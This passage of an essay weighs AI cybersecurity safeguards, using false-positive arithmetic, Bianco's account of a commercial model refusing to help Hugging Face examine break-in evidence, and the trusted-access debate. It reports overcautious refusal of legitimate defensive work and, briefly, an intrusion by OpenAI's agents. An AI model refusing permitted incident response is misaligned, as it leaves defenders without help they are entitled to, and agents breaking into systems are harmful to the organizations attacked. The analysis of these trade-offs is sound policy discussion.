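When malicious requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks can be legitimate. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 cybersecurity requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 91.5% of those and 2% of the legitimate ones. It would block about 92 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so roughly 96% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards create more friction than it ultimately wants and may interrupt work unrelated to security.

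David Bianco of Cisco Talos, the technology company's security research group, makes the complaint on behalf of defenders in *The safety penalty* (2026). His main example is Hugging Face's response to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help examine the evidence, and the model refused. Switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Bianco points out that most organizations couldn't make that switch during an emergency, while attackers can choose a less restricted model from the start. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready.

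The complaint is fair, though one incident can't show how common such delays are. Bianco also argues that the restrictions were once worth tolerating because restricted models reasoned better than open ones, but that open models have since closed most of that gap. In the tests described above, however, the gap was still substantial for exploit writing and long attacks. If developers removed the restrictions on their best models, attackers would gain those abilities months earlier than they would from open models.

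Developers' main answer is trusted access, which gives vetted defenders a more permissive model than the public gets. OpenAI has made at least one restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive over time, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for Mythos Preview, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues describe this as a head start, since GLM-5.3 arrived within about five months. But systems stay vulnerable until the flaws are patched, so the number of patches installed in those months would better measure how much the head start helped.

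Trusted access also tends to favor large organizations. Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, rather than controlled by a few companies, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. Critics of its approach replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and change a model. Both points are right, and the first is a reason to make trusted access broader and faster. Volunteers who maintain a popular program may need it more than a bank with a hundred specialists.

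In an emergency, a defender can't wait a week for approval. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that incident responders were already strained in October 2026, after a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures. Developers could approve response teams in advance and staff an emergency line for people whose work a safeguard has blocked. They could also publish how often safeguards stop verified defenders and how long each appeal takes, because nobody can tell whether a lower trigger does more good than harm without those figures.
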